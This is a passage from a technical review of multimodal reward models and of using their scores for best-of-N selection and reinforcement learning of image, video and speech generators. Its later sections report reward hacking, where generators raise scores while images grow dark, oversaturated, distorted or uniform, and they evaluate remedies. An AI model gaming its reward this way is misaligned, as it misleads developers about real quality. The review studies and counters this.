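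The 12-point gain without ties is still unlikely to be due to chance. Training on pairs of answers about images gave most of it, perhaps because those pairs teach the model to check an output against a request in any modality. The change of method may also have helped, since the untrained model compared two clips in one prompt, where position can influence the choice, while the trained model scored each clip separately. All the clips came from one generator, Tango, so the result may not hold for other kinds of sound.

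### Models trained on audio preferences

In 2026, several groups trained reward models on preferences that involve sound, or prepared data for such models, but they used very different labels. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a reasoning model on 41,000 pairs: 17,000 about images, 12,200 about video and 11,800 about audio. Each pair contains answers to the same question from two models of different ability. GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro scored both answers on five criteria, and the developers discarded pairs when the two scorers disagreed about the winner.

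No person labelled any training pair, so the model learned the preferences of two other models, including any errors they share. The audio pairs are text answers about recordings, so they don't teach the model to judge whether a generated voice or sound is good. The trained model scored 66.8% on a test of audio answers. Kong and colleagues report that training on all three modalities gave the best overall results, and that removing any one of them lowered accuracy on the others too. This supports the idea that learning to judge one modality helps a model judge others, at least for understanding tasks.

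VA-Judger learned from human choices between clips with sound. Huang and colleagues started from Qwen3-Omni and trained it in three stages:

1. It imitated Gemini 3.1 Pro's written verdicts on 4,390 easy pairs, each with clips from two generators of clearly different quality.
2. People labelled 9,146 harder pairs, each with two clips from the same generator. Gemini wrote explanations, and the developers kept the 4,436 that agreed with both the human choice and the criteria people had marked.
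3. Reinforcement learning used the two-part reward described above.

The second-stage filter kept fewer than half of the human-labelled pairs and removed those on which Gemini disagreed with people. A judge trained only on the remaining pairs would miss many of the cases where human labels add the most. Reinforcement learning can make up for this because it doesn't need explanations from Gemini.

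VA-Judger was 66.0% accurate on new pairs similar to its harder training pairs, compared with 54.8% for Qwen3-Omni. On clips from commercial generators that weren't in its training data, it was 63.4% accurate, compared with 55.0% for Qwen3-Omni. The benefit of training therefore carried over to new generators, but VA-Judger's choices still differed from people's on more than a third of those pairs.

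For music, *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) provides 4,027 human preferences between outputs of 23 models. The prompts combine descriptions, lyrics and sometimes a reference recording. Qwen3-Omni labelled a second set for musicality and for how well the music follows the prompt. The human set, which reserves 500 pairs for testing, is much smaller than the set of 99,000 speech comparisons used for SpeechJudge.

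None of these projects trained a single model on human preferences for speech, music, sound effects, images and text. A developer who wants one could combine the public datasets, but would have to test the model on each kind of sound separately.

### What other training recipes found

Adding more data of the same kind has brought diminishing returns. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 public pairs, its accuracy on M-JudgeBench rose only from 50.8% to 53.5%. They then used a tree search to generate 13,000 more pairs. Starting from a question about an image, a model tried many possible next steps and continued from them, producing short and long solutions, some right and some wrong. The right solution is shorter in some pairs and longer in others, so a judge can't pick it by length.

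Adding these pairs to the supervised training raised accuracy to 57.5%. Using them for reinforcement learning instead, together with 16,000 of the public pairs, raised it to 62.4%. On the questions designed to expose length bias, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 44.5%, which is still below chance. But accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench stayed at about 65% to 66%, so the new pairs mainly corrected the weakness they were designed for.

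Reinforcement learning also helped a judge handle a new question format. Wu and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six yes-or-no tasks about images, such as whether a picture matches its prompt or whether it is unsafe. They measured F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the "yes" and "no" answers.

| Training | Average on the six tasks | Image match, choosing between two | Safety, choosing between two |
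|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, all tasks together | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

On the six trained tasks, Wu and colleagues' joint reinforcement-learning model did no better than joint supervised training, although they describe it as the best overall. It did better when comparing two images, a format absent from its training. In those comparisons, the supervised model did worse than the untrained one, especially on safety. A developer who expects the grading instructions to change should test a trained judge on a format it hasn't seen.

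The choice of base model can matter more than its size. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the same data and averaged their scores on three multimodal benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.2% and InternVL3-8B scored 72.1%, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored only 81.1%. A larger reward head helped up to a point. On VL-RewardBench, a single layer scored 71.2% and two layers with a nonlinear function between them scored 76.5%, but heads with three to five layers scored lower than the two-layer head.

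Chen and colleagues found that some questions in the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for invented visual details also appear in RLAIF-V, a common source of training pairs. They removed the overlap before training. Jin and colleagues trained on 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V and scored 94.2% on this part of the benchmark. BaseReward, whose training data also included RLAIF-V, scored 92.2%. These two scores are probably too high unless the developers also removed the shared questions.

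### Whether adding modalities makes a model worse at judging text

Jin and colleagues' scoring model judged text about as well after training on the full mixture (85.8%) as after training on text alone (85.2%), a difference of two pairs out of 366. It judged text worse when they trained it only on generated images and video, and also when they left out the written criteria. UnifiedReward, whose developers concentrated on images and video, scored 68.6% on the same text task, though it also has a different base model. Kong and colleagues report better text judging after training on images, video and audio, so text pairs aren't always necessary if the other pairs consist of written answers.

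Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B once on seven text and image datasets and once on only the four text datasets among them. Adding the image data did not improve its results on two text benchmarks. Two text-only Qwen models of similar size did better than both versions after training on the same text data. The image data therefore did little harm, but starting from a multimodal model may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

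Transfer in the other direction, from text to multimodal tasks, was stronger. A judge trained on 63,000 text preferences averaged 71.5% on the multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0% for one trained on two million preference pairs about images. But the text-trained judge scored only 62.6% on questions about invented visual details, compared with 95.5% for the image-trained judge. A small set of text preferences is thus a useful addition to multimodal training data, although it can't replace pairs that require the model to process visual or audio input.

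Zhang and colleagues recommend separate reward models for text and for multimodal material, with software that picks one based on the input. This setup makes sense for a developer who grades a lot of plain text and has the resources to maintain two models. If most of the outputs contain images or sound, Jin and colleagues' results suggest that one model is enough, as long as its training data include text answers and written criteria.

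## Using a multimodal reward to select outputs and train models

A developer can use a judge's score without training the generator, by generating several outputs for each prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. This method is called *best-of-N*. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Both methods are designed to raise the score, so a higher score doesn't show that the outputs got better.

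### Keeping the best of several outputs

Hu and colleagues tested seven judges as selectors on four tasks. For each prompt, a generator produced eight outputs and the judge picked one through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. Using GPT-5 as the selector raised the image generator FLUX's score from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o's score from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images.

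The EMMA result is hard to interpret because a judge that can solve a problem can pick the answer that matches its own solution without assessing the answers any further. GPT-5 probably did this some of the time. In the benchmark's text-only reasoning pairs with one wrong answer, GPT-5 chose the right answer 80% of the time and GPT-4o only 57%, so GPT-4o would have been much worse at choosing among its own answers. Much of the 13-point gain therefore probably comes from GPT-5's greater ability to solve such problems. If GPT-5's own score on EMMA is well above 45%, a developer who only wants correct answers should use GPT-5 to answer the questions directly.

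A selector also can't help when all eight answers are wrong. Suppose each answer has an independent chance p of being right, and the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability a. Each round of the tournament then raises the chance to

p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

If GPT-4o answers 32% of questions correctly (p) and GPT-5 picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer (a), the expected accuracy is 45% after one round, 60% after two and 74% after three. The actual accuracy after three rounds was 45%, so either GPT-4o tended to fail the same questions on every attempt, or GPT-5 judged EMMA answers less accurately than the benchmark pairs.

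Across all four tasks, a judge's benchmark accuracy correlated with the score of the outputs it selected, with coefficients above 0.8. With only seven judges, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.97, although the pattern held for all the generators.

Chan and colleagues ran a similar test with sound. MiniCPM-o-2.6 wrote 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to each question, and judges of different strengths selected one. Most judges helped more as the number of answers grew. With 16 answers, the judges' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.94 on OmniBench and 0.72 on DailyOmni. The DailyOmni figure is the better guide to new material because some of the benchmark's questions came from OmniBench. On DailyOmni, the benchmark score accounts for about half of the variance in results between judges (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

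The score of a selected output is usually too high, because selection favours outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose that output quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. This judge would order 75% of pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of eight outputs would, on average, score about 2.0 above the mean, but its quality would be only 1.0 above, so half of the apparent improvement would be error. Selection with this judge would still be worthwhile, although a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.4.

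### Training an image generator on a score

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the small scorer PickScore as the reward. The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps. Training works as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt. Training adds fresh noise at every step, so that the images differ and the software can calculate how likely each step was. It uses 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which makes training more than four times as fast.
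2. PickScore scores each finished image.
3. The software converts each score into a GRPO advantage: its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations.
4. Training makes the steps behind above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely.
5. A penalty grows as the generator's predictions move away from those of the original model. Its size depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

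The average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31. On a separate set of prompts, four other automatic metrics also rose, including ImageReward, which went from 0.87 to 1.28. This check is weaker than it seems because ImageReward was also trained on people's choices between images and may favor the same kinds of images as PickScore.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge with 26 billion parameters to compare a new image with a good earlier one. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. Training calculates how each change to the image would alter that probability and adjusts the generator accordingly, rather than comparing advantages within a group. Human evaluators then checked whether images for 240 prompts contained what the prompts described, and the score for ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 generator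 rose from 74.1 to 84.8 out of 100.

For video, people compared clips made before and after training. The share who found the new clip better exceeded the share who found it worse by 49 percentage points. Both evaluations focused on how well the outputs matched the prompt, so a generator could do well on them even if its outputs became less varied.

### Training a voice assistant

ParaS2S applies the same approach to speech. Yang and colleagues built a staged judge that describes the tone in text before a text model grades the reply, but it is too slow to score every reply during training. They therefore trained Qwen2.5-Omni to predict the judge's scores directly.

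The assistant, Kimi-Audio, first needed training on example replies because it answered happy and angry users in much the same way. Nearly all its replies scored badly, which left little to reward. After this training, it produced 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts, and the staged judge scored them to create training data for the faster reward model. In the final stage, the assistant gave eight replies to each spoken prompt, the reward model scored them from 1 to 5, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. This stage used up to 100,000 prompts and needed no labels for the user's tone.

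Compared with training on examples alone, reinforcement learning raised the staged judge's average score from 3.96 to 4.38. Because this judge is nearly the same one that supplied the reward, Yang and colleagues also had ten listeners rate the responses. These listeners knew little about the project and had not helped design the judge. Their average rose from 4.00 to 4.30, about 70% of the judge's gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the gap may arise because ordinary listeners tolerate small mismatches in tone. Some may also come from errors in the judge's scoring that the assistant learned to exploit.

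Training also strengthens any questionable preference in the reward. On synthetic speech, the largest gain was in adapting to the user's gender, a doubtful criterion on which the judge's score rose from 3.53 to 4.24.

An assistant trained on 20 hours of examples plus reinforcement learning did better than one trained on 100 hours of examples alone. But with only five hours of examples, reinforcement learning didn't help, because the assistant produced too few good replies to train a reliable reward model.

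### When the reward rises and the outputs get worse

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Its effects on images are often easy to see. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on UnifiedReward's scores in *Pref-GRPO*, the scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2 as the reward, the colours became oversaturated.

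Liu and colleagues measured the damage by training with and without the KL penalty. Their three rewards were a rule that checks the number, colour and position of objects, a measure of correct lettering, and PickScore. They used DeQA and ImageReward as outside checks.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.63 objects, 0.59 lettering, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 |
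| Objects | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

A generator can place every object correctly in an ugly picture, because the object rule doesn't cover appearance. In the PickScore run without a penalty, the generator converged on a single style and produced nearly the same picture from different random noise. Metrics that score one image at a time can't detect this loss of variety, so the run looks harmless in the table.

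Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, and an object detector led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. Under every reward, they found distorted objects and duplicated limbs. GPT-4o then graded images from the seven-billion-parameter version on prompts from WISE, the test of world knowledge:

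| Reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 and defect detector | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2, object detector and defect detector | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPSv2 made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. The smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro improved on all three measures under the same reward, probably because it started from a much lower level. The same reward can therefore help a weak generator and harm a stronger one. GPT-4o's scores may be unreliable here, since it was close to chance on Hu and colleagues' difficult pairs from WISE, although averaging over many images may reduce the error.

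### How well the remedies work

Of the methods for limiting drift, the KL penalty has the clearest evidence in its favour. It kept the object score at 0.95 and prevented nearly all of the fall in DeQA, although training took longer. It also preserved variety in the PickScore run. In Yang and colleagues' work on speech, removing the penalty made the assistant much worse at general conversation, while too strong a penalty stopped it from learning to respond to tone.

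However, the penalty restrains good and bad changes alike, and DeQA misses some of the bad ones. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one intact image and one with a visible defect. DeQA scored the intact image higher in only 51% of the pairs, so a stable DeQA score doesn't rule out defects such as extra limbs. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) limits the size of individual updates more effectively, but acknowledges that this can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

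**Combining rewards.** HPSv2 and the object detector together did better than either alone on all three measures in the table. They make different mistakes, so an image that exploits a flaw in one may score badly on the other. This protection fails when the rewards share a weakness. HPSv2 was right on 53% of the 202 pairs, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of them. Hong and colleagues also tested an existing setup with four rewards, which had the same weighted total as the two-reward combination (0.516).

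**Adding human labels.** Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to build a detector for the defects that the other rewards missed. Software repeatedly rewrote a question about defects until Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers matched the labels well. The reward is the probability that the model finds no defect. The detector chose the intact image in 80% of the pairs, though this figure may be too high if some of the same images were used to tune the question. Adding this reward to the other two raised realism from 0.570 to 0.647. It also lowered visual appeal, which would be expected if the colours became less exaggerated.

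This is encouraging for so few labels, but the evidence comes from model graders and covers only one round of labelling. A generator that learns to avoid the known defects may develop others, so a developer should expect to label new outputs as training continues.

Wang and colleagues attribute some reward hacking to the way GRPO scales small differences in reward. If four similar images score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704, GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same advantages, so almost meaningless differences affect training as strongly as large ones.

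They instead compare every image with every other and use each image's win rate as the reward. They report a gain of 5.84% on their own benchmark, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and less reward hacking. Their explanation is incomplete. If the judge ranks the four images consistently, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same four advantages as before. Comparing pairs can help if the judge orders similar images more reliably when it compares them directly, or if inconsistent verdicts bring the win rates closer together. It doesn't remove the judge's biases, so training with a judge that always prefers the darker image will still make the images darker.

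In a check with human evaluators, Wu and colleagues found that replacing single scores with comparisons against a reference image raised the score for matching the prompt from 71.6 to 73.0 for FLUX and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Seedream. These gains are small, and comparing every pair in a group takes far more computation than scoring each image once.

**Using a larger judge.** The size of the judge mattered more in Wu and colleagues' experiments, at least for Seedream. The last two columns give human evaluators' scores for the generators after training. Before training, the scores were 74.1 and 67.0.

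| Judge's parameters | Accuracy on pairs like its training data | Accuracy on other datasets | Seedream after training | FLUX after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that large judges resist hacking. Their evidence is that the rewards from large judges still varied widely late in training, while the variation almost disappeared with small judges. The images may have varied too, but erratic scoring could also explain the varied rewards. The human scores are better evidence that larger judges help, although those scores don't measure defects or variety. Larger judges also add a lot of computation, because reinforcement learning requires a score for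 every output.

*PromptEcho* (2026) uses an existing vision-language model's prediction loss as the reward, so developers don't have to train a judge. It reports win-rate gains of 26.8 and 16.2 percentage points for two recent image generators on a test of how well images match detailed prompts. A developer could switch to a stronger vision-language model later, but would still have to check the generated images for defects and loss of variety.

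### Why an accurate judge can be a poor training target

Wu and colleagues found that their judge with two billion parameters was four points more accurate than the one with four billion on pairs like the judges' training data, but Seedream scored 4.2 points lower after training with the smaller judge than with the larger one. The judges' accuracy on other datasets better predicted Seedream's score after training. However, the judges with four and eight billion parameters were equally accurate on those datasets, and Seedream's scores after training with them still differed by 2.1 points.

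An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but random and consistent errors affect training differently. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so they mainly slow training down, while a consistent error pushes the generator in the same direction every time. A judge that is right 65% of the time with random errors may be better for training than one that is right 75% of the time but always prefers brighter colours.

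A judge's serious error can also have little effect on its test accuracy if the images that reveal it are rare in the test set. Suppose a judge always prefers oversaturated images, and this makes it choose wrongly in only 4% of the test pairs. A generator trained with this judge can learn to make every image oversaturated, and the judge will reward it each time. The test accuracy doesn't reflect this because the test used only images that existed before training.

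Training also requires harder comparisons than most benchmarks contain. The images in each group come from the same generator and prompt, and even the best judges were less accurate when comparing pairs of such images. If a judge gives every image in a group the same score, as the object detector often would, the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

A short trial run is therefore a better test of a judge than benchmark accuracy alone. A developer can train the generator for a few hundred steps and have people compare outputs from before and after, without telling them which is which. If the reward has risen but people don't prefer the new outputs, the judge is rewarding something else. The developer should also compare several outputs from each prompt side by side, since a loss of variety won't show up in ratings of single outputs.
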